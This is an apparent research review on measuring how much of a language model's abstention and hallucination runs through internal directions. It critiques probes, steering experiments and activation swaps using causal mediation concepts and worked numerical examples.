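No outside influence can enter unnoticed either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, meaning that their components fully account for how an input becomes an output. The model also reads both questions in every pair, so we are not comparing self-selected groups of treated and untreated units. Rerunning the model therefore deals with all four confounding conditions for the effect of replacing one text with another.

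### Interventional effects

Researchers who study people can avoid the cross-world problem by estimating interventional effects instead of natural effects. To define an interventional effect, they replace each person's own mediator value with a random draw from the values found under one of the treatments, among people with the same C. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) notes that an experiment could in principle do this, whereas no experiment could test a natural effect in people. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) adds that researchers can still estimate interventional effects when the treatment affects a mediator-outcome confounder. However, the direct and indirect interventional effects need not add up to the total effect.

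In a network, the equivalent is to give each known question the projection of a randomly chosen unknown question instead of that of the unknown question it is paired with. This can greatly change the measured fraction. Suppose half the pairs concern athletes and half concern novels. For athletes, the projection is 3 on known questions and 8 on unknown ones, but it doesn't affect whether the model abstains. For novels, the projection is 3 on both, but the model would always abstain if it were 8. Using the paired question's projection therefore has no effect, while using a random one gives about half the known novel questions a projection of 8, and the model abstains on them.

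Installing each partner's own projection changes no replies, so the natural effect is zero. With random donors, half the novel questions receive a projection of 8 from an athlete question and the model abstains on them, so abstention rises by 25 points overall. Drawing donors only from the same topic would return the effect to zero.

Random draws are most useful where no partner exists, as with most unknown questions from real users. They also help when there are several mediators. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) notes that the effects remain well defined even if nobody knows which mediator influences which, or if the mediators share hidden causes. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, for example, estimates separate effects through body mass index and depression, plus a remainder for the dependence between them.

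Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, apply the same method to neural networks. They train an added component so that the output depends only on vectors for labeled concepts, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly, which makes the direct effect zero by construction. They also include a term for interactions among the concepts. An ordinary language model has no such guarantee, so a study of a single direction has to measure how much of the effect bypasses that direction.

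### Pairs that differ in more than knowledge

Rerunning the model measures the effect of swapping one text for another. A researcher who calls this the effect of missing knowledge has to assume that the two texts differ in no other way that matters.

Suppose every unknown name in a test set is longer than its known partner, and long names alone raise abstention by 10 points. Of the 50-point total effect in the running example, only 40 points come from missing knowledge. Removal lowers abstention by 25 points, for an apparent share of 0.50. If the two effects add, these measurements are consistent with a share for knowledge of 15/40 (0.38) when the name-length effect runs entirely through the projection, or 25/40 (0.63) when it runs entirely through the bypass.

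Fame is harder to separate from knowledge, because models know more about famous people. When asked about a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized his name but didn't know the answer. Pairing that question with one about Karpathy that the model can answer would hold fame and name length fixed, although the two questions would be about different facts.

Topic can mislead in the same way. If most known questions concern sport and most unknown ones concern chemistry, a direction that encodes chemistry will separate them well. Fotouhi and colleagues sorted prompts into three topics and found that one model's rate of toxic replies ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% across them. After they adjusted for topic, responsibility for the toxic replies was spread over more of the model's MLPs. They expect topic to confound studies of hallucination too, but they didn't test this.

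A useful check is to build control pairs in which the model knows both answers but the names differ in length, fame or topic as much as they do in the main test. The total effect and the effect of the edit should both be close to zero for these pairs.

### Several ways to set one projection

Consistency requires a mediator value to have the same effect however it comes about. Imai and colleagues give an example of a violation, in which the outcome depends on whether someone assigned the value or it arose naturally.

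In the toy example, Michael Batkin's vector is (3, 8), with a projection of 8.2, and a researcher wants to give it Michael Jordan's projection of 3.2. At least four edits do this:

- subtracting 5 × v, which gives (0, 4)
- shrinking the whole vector by 61%, which gives about (1.2, 3.1)
- changing only the second number, which gives (3, 1.75)
- copying Jordan's entire vector, (4, 1)

Different edits can produce the same projection but pass different vectors to the later layers, which may respond differently. The abstention rate on unknown questions at a projection of 3.2 therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies the edit, including the layer and the token positions. Subtracting along v is the natural choice for testing v because it leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged, but holding those components fixed is a convention.

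Researchers also choose different target values. Mueller lists the average activation over general text, a value from an unrelated input, and zero, and regards zero as generally unprincipled unless it is the unit's default. The installation and removal shares, as defined here, require the partner's own value.

### States that no question produces

In a study of people, a positivity failure shows up as missing data. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, looked for such gaps in data on 6,224 university students. They examined whether childhood exposure to violence affects violence toward dating partners through religious involvement. Estimating Y(1, Z0) requires exposed students at every level of religious involvement found among similar unexposed students, but several subgroups had none at some level. The opposite combination,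 Y(0, Z1), had no such gap. The data can therefore support one way of splitting a total effect but not the other.

The same could happen with known and unknown names. Suppose the model knows some obscure athletes whose names give projections as high as 8.2, while no unknown name gives a projection below 5. Installation then gives a known name a high projection, as happens in some ordinary cases. Removal gives an unknown name a projection of 3.2, which is lower than any unknown name ordinarily gives.

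Chatton and colleagues distinguish gaps that arise by chance from structural ones, which no statistical procedure can repair. If the gap is due to chance, a larger set of questions might include an unknown name with a low projection. But if the model's early layers derive both recall and the projection from the same signal, the gap is structural, and adding questions won't produce such a name. Fotouhi and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem, because a question completely determines the activations it produces. They compressed the questions and the activations to 25 dimensions so that different questions would overlap more.

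An edited network gives an answer even if the combination created by the edit never occurs naturally. That answer shows how the edited network behaves, but it may mostly reflect how the later layers process an input unlike any in training. The Karpathy error suggests that some unknown questions do naturally produce a familiarity signal. But a natural case with the same projection as the edited one may differ from it in every other dimension, so comparing projections alone isn't enough to tell whether an edit is realistic.

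### What the direction stands for

A share can be measured correctly even if the direction doesn't represent what we think it does. Itai and colleagues' pairs include a real novel and an invented one, *Starlight Reverie*. A direction computed from such pairs might encode "this book doesn't exist" rather than "I don't know the answer". Removing it could make the model name an author for the invented book, and the removal share would be right for those pairs. But removing it might have no effect when the model is asked about a real novel whose author it never learned. Testing the direction on unknown facts about real books would distinguish the two interpretations.

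A direction can also be a noisy proxy for the quantity that the model uses. *MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026) describes this problem in biology, where researchers measure DNA damage because they can't easily measure oxidative stress.

Suppose the later layers in the toy example use only the second number in the vector, which is 1 for Jordan and 8 for Batkin. Removal along v lowers Batkin's number from 8 to 4, closing 4/7 of the gap between the two. If abstention depends only on that number and rises in proportion to it, the measured share is 0.57, even though a single direction carries the whole effect. A low share for one candidate therefore doesn't rule out a better direction nearby.

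### Which questions the share describes

A share also depends on the set of questions. Suppose that for athletes the total effect is 60 points and removing the direction reduces it by 36, a share of 0.60, while for novels the total effect is 20 points and removal reduces it by 2, a share of 0.10. With equal numbers of each, the overall share is 38/80, or 0.48. If 80% of the questions concern novels, the share for the same model falls to 0.31.

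The total effect depends on which questions a study uses. Qwen3-1.7B never abstained on the obscure older facts in Kazei's test, so a study using only those facts would find no abstention for any direction to mediate. If a researcher keeps only pairs in which the model answers the known question and abstains on the unknown one, the total effect is 100 points by construction.

### When researchers only measure the projection

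A study that records projections without editing them needs all the original conditions. In the example above, the mediation formula gave 45% for Y(1, Z0), and therefore a removal share of 0.50. But suppose the projection has no effect on later layers, and some unknown names sound familiar, which both lowers the projection and makes the model guess. The recorded data would be identical, but setting the projection to a low value would leave abstention at 70%, so the true removal share would be zero.

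Recording familiarity as well does not fix the standard formula, because the question also affects familiarity. Positivity also becomes hard to satisfy in practice, because the better a direction separates known from unknown questions, the fewer unknown questions with low projections are left to average over. A perfect separator leaves none. Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, but not to determine whether one exists.

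### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the 30 papers they reviewed had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. By their count, 19 to 26 papers, depending on how strict the coding rules were, offered a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. For activation patching, they would like papers to state assumptions such as that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits and that the metric reflects the behavior of interest.

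The CPR paper has an example of such a section. It lists four conditions, states that heart rhythm violates one, and therefore treats the rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound rather than a corrected estimate.

The audit is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline number. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the omission is across the field. The coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. The evidence about full papers comes from a separate audit of 10, in which a single coder found no dedicated section but judged that six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

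The two coders also disagreed about what counts as disclosure. On the 30 papers, they gave the same rating 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A missing section doesn't make an estimate wrong. A paper that reruns a model with a fully specified edit has dealt with the confounding of projection and answer even if it doesn't mention the condition, but its readers still need to know how closely the questions matched.

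## What accurate probes and strong steering do and do not show

Much of the evidence about candidate directions comes from probes and steering, which are easier to run than a swap between matched questions. Papers often report the results as percentages, which readers can mistake for the direction's share of the total effect. A direction can score perfectly on both tests and still account for none of that effect.

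### A perfect score with a share of zero

Suppose an early layer writes two numbers into the residual stream. The first, u, is 1 on every unknown question and 0 on every known one. The second, s, is 1 on 70% of unknown questions and 20% of known ones, and 0 on the rest. The last layer computes

score = 0 × u + 2 × s − 1

and the model abstains if the score is positive. It therefore abstains on 70% of unknown questions and 20% of known ones, as in the running example.

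A probe that reads u classifies all of the questions correctly, while one that reads s classifies only 75% correctly, so choosing a direction by probe accuracy would wrongly select u. Because u has a weight of 0 in the score, swapping it between matched questions changes no replies. Both shares are therefore 0 for u, whereas both are 1 for s.

A real network might compute a number like u for some other purpose. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true from false statements along a linear direction. In its training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, so tracking truth helps the model predict the text that follows. A direction learned for this reason need not affect whether the model abstains.

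Steering can mislead too. Add one more term to the score:

score = 2 × s − 1 + 3 × max(0, u − 2)

The new term is zero on every ordinary question, because u is never above 1. If a researcher adds 3 to u, the term becomes at least 3 and the model always abstains.

| Edit | Abstention on known questions | Abstention on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 70% |
| Swap u between partners | 20% | 70% |
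| Swap s between partners | 70% | 20% |
| Add 3 to u | 100% | 100% |

Steering along u also passes the usual control, a comparison with a random push of the same size. In a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, a random push of length 3 typically changes any one number by about 0.06, too little to change a reply here. The steering effect also depends on the size of the push. On known questions, adding 2 to u has no effect, and adding 2.5 raises abstention by the full 80 points.

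This network is contrived, and a direction that passes these tests is still a better candidate than one that fails them. But passing them does not guarantee that any minimum share of the model's hallucination or abstention runs through that direction.

### The entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues found their directions in 2024 by asking Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each latent in a sparse autoencoder, they subtracted the fraction of known names that activated it from the fraction of unknown names that did. They then looked for latents that separated known from unknown names well even on the entity type where each latent did worst.

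The best latents were in the middle layers. The chosen "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 2B activates on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latents were more active and the "known" latents less active, as the researchers had predicted.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering the chat version of the model along the "unknown" latent's direction made it abstain nearly every time, while steering along the "known" latent's direction slightly reduced abstention. Steering along ten random latents served as a comparison.

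The push was about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself, so its effect doesn't show what the natural difference does.

The researchers also found that the "unknown" direction reduces the attention of the heads that normally retrieve facts about the entity. Strong steering along this direction on a known name may therefore cause abstention by blocking recall, even if the model's ordinary abstentions have another cause.

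A further experiment is closer to a removal test. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and abstention fell sharply. This suggests that the model depends on the direction, but it doesn't measure the removal share. The edit affects every layer and token, including places where the direction may do something unrelated, and it doesn't replace the unknown question's value along the direction with that of its known partner. The researchers used the random latents as a control for steering but not for this edit. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring the removal share requires natural values and matched questions, as in Che and Li's test.

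### Why a 30% cut is not a 30% share

Ji and colleagues identify a direction they call the verbal uncertainty feature. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on the questions that drew the most doubtful answers and on those that drew the least doubtful ones, as scored by Llama 3.1 70B. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them less so. A direction computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

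The method for reducing hallucinations samples several answers to each question and checks whether they agree. It then steers the model along this direction only on questions it flags as likely hallucinations, and steers harder when the model's words express much less doubt than the samples suggest. This reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average across four models, with reductions ranging from 21% for Llama 3.1 70B to 38% for Mistral 7B.

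The 30% is a fraction of all the confident hallucinations the model produced, so it is not a share, which would divide by the gap between known and unknown questions. The numerator also depends on the researchers' choices. Ji and colleagues note that changing the steering strength changes the trade-off between hallucinations and correct answers. Improving the detector that flags questions would also change the figure, even if the model stayed the same.

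In a confident hallucination, the model expressed little doubt. Steering adds the missing doubt, so the resulting drop in hallucinations measures how the model responds to a signal it didn't produce itself, rather than how much its ordinary signal contributes on questions where it does express doubt.

Ji and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the direction with random vectors of the same strength on the flagged questions. These are the rates of confident hallucination for Llama 3.1 8B:

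| Question set | No steering | Random vectors | Verbal uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Averaged over the three sets, random vectors produced about 43% of the reduction in confident errors, and on TriviaQA they produced 3.2 of the 4.3 points. Simply disturbing the model on questions it is likely to get wrong removes some of these errors.

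Confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points on average, but hallucinations of any kind fell by only 6.7. The other 3.4 points came from answers that were still wrong but now hedged, not from abstentions.

### Contextual hallucinations and common misconceptions

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, studied contextual hallucinations, which are claims that the text given to the model doesn't support. These differ from confabulations because the information is in the prompt. They gave one model a news article followed by a summary sentence, and trained a linear probe on its activation at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, reached 0.99 on one set of news articles. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts the opening, it was 0.75 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.84 for the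 27B model.

For the steering test, the researchers had Gemma 2 2B write 128 news summaries at each of several steering strengths. GPT-4.1 judged that 35% of the summaries contained hallucinations at the most negative strength and 86% at the most positive. Part of that 51-point rise may reflect a drop in repetition, from 84% of summaries to under 5%, because a summary that keeps repeating itself has less room for invented details. The researchers also ran the probe for Gemma 2 9B on a million unrelated passages and found that the lowest values came from repetitive text, so the direction may partly track repetition.

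The probe's training data also doesn't provide a natural gap in Gemma's own behavior to divide the 51 points by, because other models wrote the supported and unsupported sentences.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled steering test. They trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Across 11 models, the probes had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

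They then added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B at every token of one layer, on 617 held-out questions. Without steering, the model got 56% wrong. The strongest steering toward "incorrect" raised this to 61%, and the strongest toward "correct" lowered it to 52%, a difference of 9.1 points between the two. A random direction changed the error rate by −0.8 points and an orthogonal direction by −0.3. Across six models, the effect of the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

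The controls make general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the effect. But the 9.1 points combine the effects of steering in both directions over a range the researchers chose, and a wider range might have given a larger or smaller number. The questions also test misconceptions, which a model may assert because it learned them, so the result is weak evidence about questions whose answers the model never learned.

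Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the activations of five models, and probes then performed at chance. They conclude that the direction is necessary, but the result shows this only for detection, because they measured the probes' AUC and not the models' answers. Erasing u from the constructed network would also make a probe that reads u fail, without changing any of the network's replies.

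Probe accuracy also depends on the questions, so a high AUC on one question set is weak evidence that a direction encodes correctness in general. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles. Training on several sets together helped the larger, instruction-tuned models.

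### Truth directions and the normalized indirect effect

An older measure comes closer to giving the share of a model's behavior that runs through a direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Meta's Llama 2 models represent simple true and false statements. They showed the model a few statements labeled true or false, then had it label a new one, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true.

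To find where the model stores the statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark patched activations from the true version into the false one, one token and layer at a time. Three groups of activations mattered: those at the city's name, those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and those at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. They suspected that the last group encodes truth and looked for a direction there.

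Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, found the same three groups when they tested whether sentences were metaphorical. The full stop therefore seems to hold several kinds of information about the sentence, and copying its whole activation doesn't isolate truth.

Truth is also easy to confuse with how probable the text is. For Llama 2 70B, the two have a correlation of 0.85 across the statements about cities, so a probe trained on those statements could be detecting either. Adding "not" to each statement changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". For this reason, Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on both the original and negated statements.

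They then added the direction to the model's activations on false statements and measured the normalized indirect effect. Let D be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect is

(D on false statements after the edit − D on false statements) / (D on true statements − D on false statements)

with each D averaged over statements. A value of 0 means that the edit did nothing. A value of 1 means that the model became as confident in false statements as it is in true ones. If D is −0.6 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, for example, an edit that raises the first to 0.3 has a normalized effect of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75.

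The formula has the same form as the installation share. Both keep the original text, change an internal state and divide the resulting effect by the natural gap between two unedited conditions. Marks and Tegmark also ran the opposite edit, subtracting the direction on true statements. The normalized effect of that edit has the form of a removal share.

But installation gives each question its own partner's projection, whereas Marks and Tegmark add the same vector to every statement, so a false statement that already has a high projection can end up with a higher one than any natural true statement. They also edit a group of activations rather than a single place. When an edit adds a vector at several layers, the additions accumulate in the residual stream, and the total shift can exceed the natural gap. They also measure how the model labels somebody else's statement, not whether it abstains.

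A normalized indirect effect is a steering effect divided by a meaningful total, which makes it easier to interpret than a raw number of points. But it measures a share of the model's ordinary behavior only if the edit matches the internal values that ordinary statements produce.

Marks and Tegmark also compared directions from different kinds of probe. The difference-of-means direction classified statements about as well as a trained probe, but it influenced the model's answers more.

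### Why the best detector can be a poor way to steer

A probe's direction can differ from the difference of means even when the probe is perfectly accurate. Suppose an activation has two numbers, k + n and n, where k is 1 for unknown questions and 0 for known ones, and n depends on the topic. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers k exactly, so the best probe's direction is (1, −1). If n has the same average for known and unknown questions, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe's direction.

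Now suppose that later layers read only the first number. A push of length 1 along the difference of means raises that number by 1. The same push along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.71, because it also changes the second number. The probe uses the second number to cancel out the topic, but the model's behavior doesn't depend on that number.

The choice of direction also affects the measured share. Suppose that, in a matched pair on the same topic, the known question has activation (n, n) and the unknown question has activation (1 + n, n). Installing the unknown question's projection along the probe's direction changes the known question's activation to (n + 0.5, n − 0.5), which closes half of the gap in the first number. If abstention rises in proportion to that number, the installation share is 0.5. Using the difference of means instead gives a share of 1. Measuring along a perfect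 detector's direction can therefore understate how much of the abstention runs through a single direction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions ranging from a probe adjusted for variation within each class to the plain difference between the class means. Because stronger steering nearly always has a larger effect, they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

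For truthfulness and for sentiment, the best probe had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all three models, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. But directions nearer the difference of means steered better. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. These percentages compare two steering effects, so they aren't shares either. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered better, at least in the main test. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 cases, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

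The separation was less clear for the concept closest to abstention. Sadeghi and Becker computed an "unknown" direction from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. They steered along it on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that are often obscure. They then sorted the model's errors by how often it repeated the same wrong answer in five more sampled replies.

| Increase in abstention, in points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
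|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, difference of means | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, best probe | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, difference of means | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Steering with the probe's direction worked almost as well as steering with the difference of means in two of the three models. But the models had already abstained on most of the questions used to define "unknown", so the direction may mainly separate abstaining from answering correctly.

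The size of a steering effect, like the share of hallucination and abstention that runs through a direction, depends on the mix of questions. Steering changed uncertain answers much more easily than confident ones, and a strong enough push in a random direction showed the same pattern. A steering test therefore partly measures how many answers were already close to changing.

### Perfect detection in Gemma 2 2B

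Galeone and colleagues at Alomana reported a wider gap between detecting invented entities and controlling abstention. Their difference-of-means direction separated real from invented entities perfectly, but steering with it reduced abstention. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder latent by up to 50 times didn't increase abstention, and disabling the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two kinds of entity didn't change behavior.

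They also removed a detection direction's component from the residual stream near the end of the network. After a question about the invented country Norlandia, the model still favored "Nor" as the next token, with almost the same probability. This is closer to a removal test than steering is, but a direction could have its effect in earlier layers and no longer matter near the end.

Some of their other directions did influence the model. They built one by subtracting the average output vector of confident opening words, such as "The", from that of cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Adding this direction reduced fabrication from about 70% of invented entities to about 40%. They built an "intervention" direction in the same way from words typical of a refusal. The two directions had a cosine of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine stayed between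 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which they interpret as a stable sign of the gap between detecting and acting.

The word lists may explain much of that stability. "I" is on the positive side of both lists, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the words' output vectors were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real output vectors don't meet those conditions, but a value near 0.12 needn't reflect anything about how models handle knowledge. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a direction can steer a model.

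They also rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the intervention direction. On a harder test, steering with the rotated direction raised abstention from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false alarm among 55 real entities. They did not compare it with the unrotated direction on that test. Their only comparison of angles used 20 invented entities. The model abstained on 85% of them with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

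Most of these experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition and a model with 2 billion parameters. They are good evidence that perfect detection can coexist with weak control, but they don't show how common this is in larger models.

### When an edit leaves the natural range

Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream vector clearly creates states that no question produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that much gentler edits can do so too. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. In their tests on language models, three common methods, including edits along a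 difference of means, moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

They also give a small network in which this matters. Its activation has four numbers, (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

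| Input | Activation | Units 1, 2, 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

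Adding the difference of means turns both class B inputs into class A, but the first input changes only because the edit activates unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The edit raises the class B average by 0.375, which equals the natural gap between the class averages, so the normalized indirect effect is 1. Two thirds of that effect comes from unit 3. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The extra term in the constructed abstention network is also a hidden pathway, but activating it took an excessively large edit, whereas an edit the size of the average natural difference activates this one.

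Moving an activation outside its natural distribution is harmless if the later layers don't respond to the change. For example, if those layers use only the second number of a vector, changing the first from 4 to 40 creates an unnatural state but has no effect. The same change is also harmless if the layers use only the sign of the first number, since 4 and 40 are both positive.

Whether a hidden pathway is a problem depends on the claim. It may be good enough for steering if it works in every setting where the model will run, but its effect can't count toward the share of the model's ordinary behavior that runs through the direction.

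Testing the model's replies may not reveal the problem. Grant and colleagues extend their network so that the edit gives the expected answer in one context but, in another, produces a third class at a value that wouldn't normally trigger it. They recommend that researchers report how far their edits move activations from natural ones, not counting deviations that later layers ignore, and test the edits in varied contexts.

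They also trained a method for swapping part of an activation between inputs, with a penalty for moving away from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without making the swaps less successful. In small synthetic tasks, edits that stayed closer to natural activations also worked better on classes left out of training. Staying close reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because even a small deviation may activate a hidden pathway.

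## Swapping natural values between matched questions

The most direct way to estimate the installation and removal shares is to run the two edits that define them. Each edit replaces one question's projection with the one its matched partner naturally produces, so nobody has to choose a steering strength. Che and Li ran these edits in October 2026 for several directions that track whether a model knows an entity, including the two latents Ferrando and colleagues published in 2024.

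### The procedure

1. Fit the candidate direction v on one set of entities, choose the layer and token there too, and then set those entities aside.
2. From fresh entities, match each known question with an unknown question of the same form, such as two questions about who directed a film.
3. Run both questions unedited. Record the replies and the two projections, Z0 for the known question and Z1 for the unknown one.
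4. Run the known question again, write Z1 into it at the chosen layer and token, and let the model generate a full reply. This is installation.
5. Run the unknown question again with Z0 written in. This is removal.
6. Label every reply as an abstention or an answer, average over the pairs, and divide the effect of each edit by the total effect.

Separate entities are necessary because a residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so with only a few hundred names, some direction will distinguish almost any two groups, even ones chosen at random.

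In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found that directions fitted on template-matched pairs of questions had consistently larger steering effects than directions fitted on questions from unrelated datasets. This is probably because the unrelated datasets also differ in topic and style.

To write a value in, change the residual vector r to

r′ = r + (q* − v·r) v / |v|²

where q* is the projection the researcher wants. The bracket is the distance still to go, and dividing by |v|² makes the formula work for a direction of any length. In the toy example, giving Michael Jordan's vector Michael Batkin's projection makes the bracket 5, so the edit adds 5 × v, or (3, 4), as before. If v were (3, 4) instead, the two names would read 16 and 41, the bracket would be 25 and |v|² would also be 25, so the edit would again add (3, 4).

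Writing a question's own value back in should change nothing, so it is a useful check on the code. The formula also works for edits at several layers, because at each layer it adds only the remaining difference between the current value and the target.

### The published latents

Che and Li first confirmed that the two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B track whether an entity is known and control abstention, as the earlier work reported. On 800 held-out entities, the "known" latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.87, and the "unknown" latent did so with an AUC of 0.75. They then steered the model with 400 times the "unknown" latent's direction, from the last token of the entity's name to the end of the prompt. This raised abstention on 400 unknown questions from 33.0% to 79.0%.

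They then set that latent to a fixed value at the last token of the name only, using another 400 unknown questions from the same pool:

| Value of the "unknown" latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of ordinary values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

Setting the latent to the value inside its natural range changed abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the value beyond that range changed abstention by 12.0 points. Neither number measures the share of abstention that runs through the latent, because the test includes no known questions. Even the smaller edit moved the latent about 11 units from its median, more than twice the average difference of 4.6 units between matched known and unknown questions.

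The swap used 148 matched pairs. Exchanging the "unknown" latent's natural values meant adding or subtracting about 16 times its direction on average, compared with 400 times in the steering test. The table shows the resulting shares, with 95% intervals, for the two latents and for a difference-of-means direction that Che and Li fitted at layer 15 in each model.

| Direction | Total effect, in points | Installation share | Removal share |
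|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| "Known" latent, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 27.7 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) |
| Difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.75 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

All four intervals for the latents include zero, but they also include substantial shares. Installing the "unknown" latent's values turned 13 answers into abstentions and 8 abstentions into answers, a net change of 5 replies out of 148. That result is still compatible with an installation share of a third. Che and Li conclude that the latents carry only a small fraction of the effect. That is the best guess, but the experiment is too small to establish it firmly. The experiment shows much more clearly that the difference of means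 has a larger removal share than either latent, because its interval lies entirely above theirs.

### The difference-of-means directions

The counts behind the last two rows of the table show how differently the two models responded.

| Abstentions | Llama 3.1 8B, of 400 | Gemma 2 2B, of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, unedited | 120 | 45 |
| Known, after installation | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown, after removal | 287 | 61 |
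| Unknown, unedited | 299 | 86 |

In Llama, the total effect is 299 − 120 = 179 replies. Installing the value produces 160 of them and removing it eliminates 12, so the interaction is (12 − 160) / 179, or −0.83. In Gemma, the total effect is 41 replies. Installing the value produces 11 of them and removing it eliminates 25, so the interaction is +0.34. Backup signals can cause a negative interaction, and signals that work only together can cause a positive one.

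Averaging the two shares would give 0.48 for Llama and 0.44 for Gemma, and make two opposite results look almost the same.

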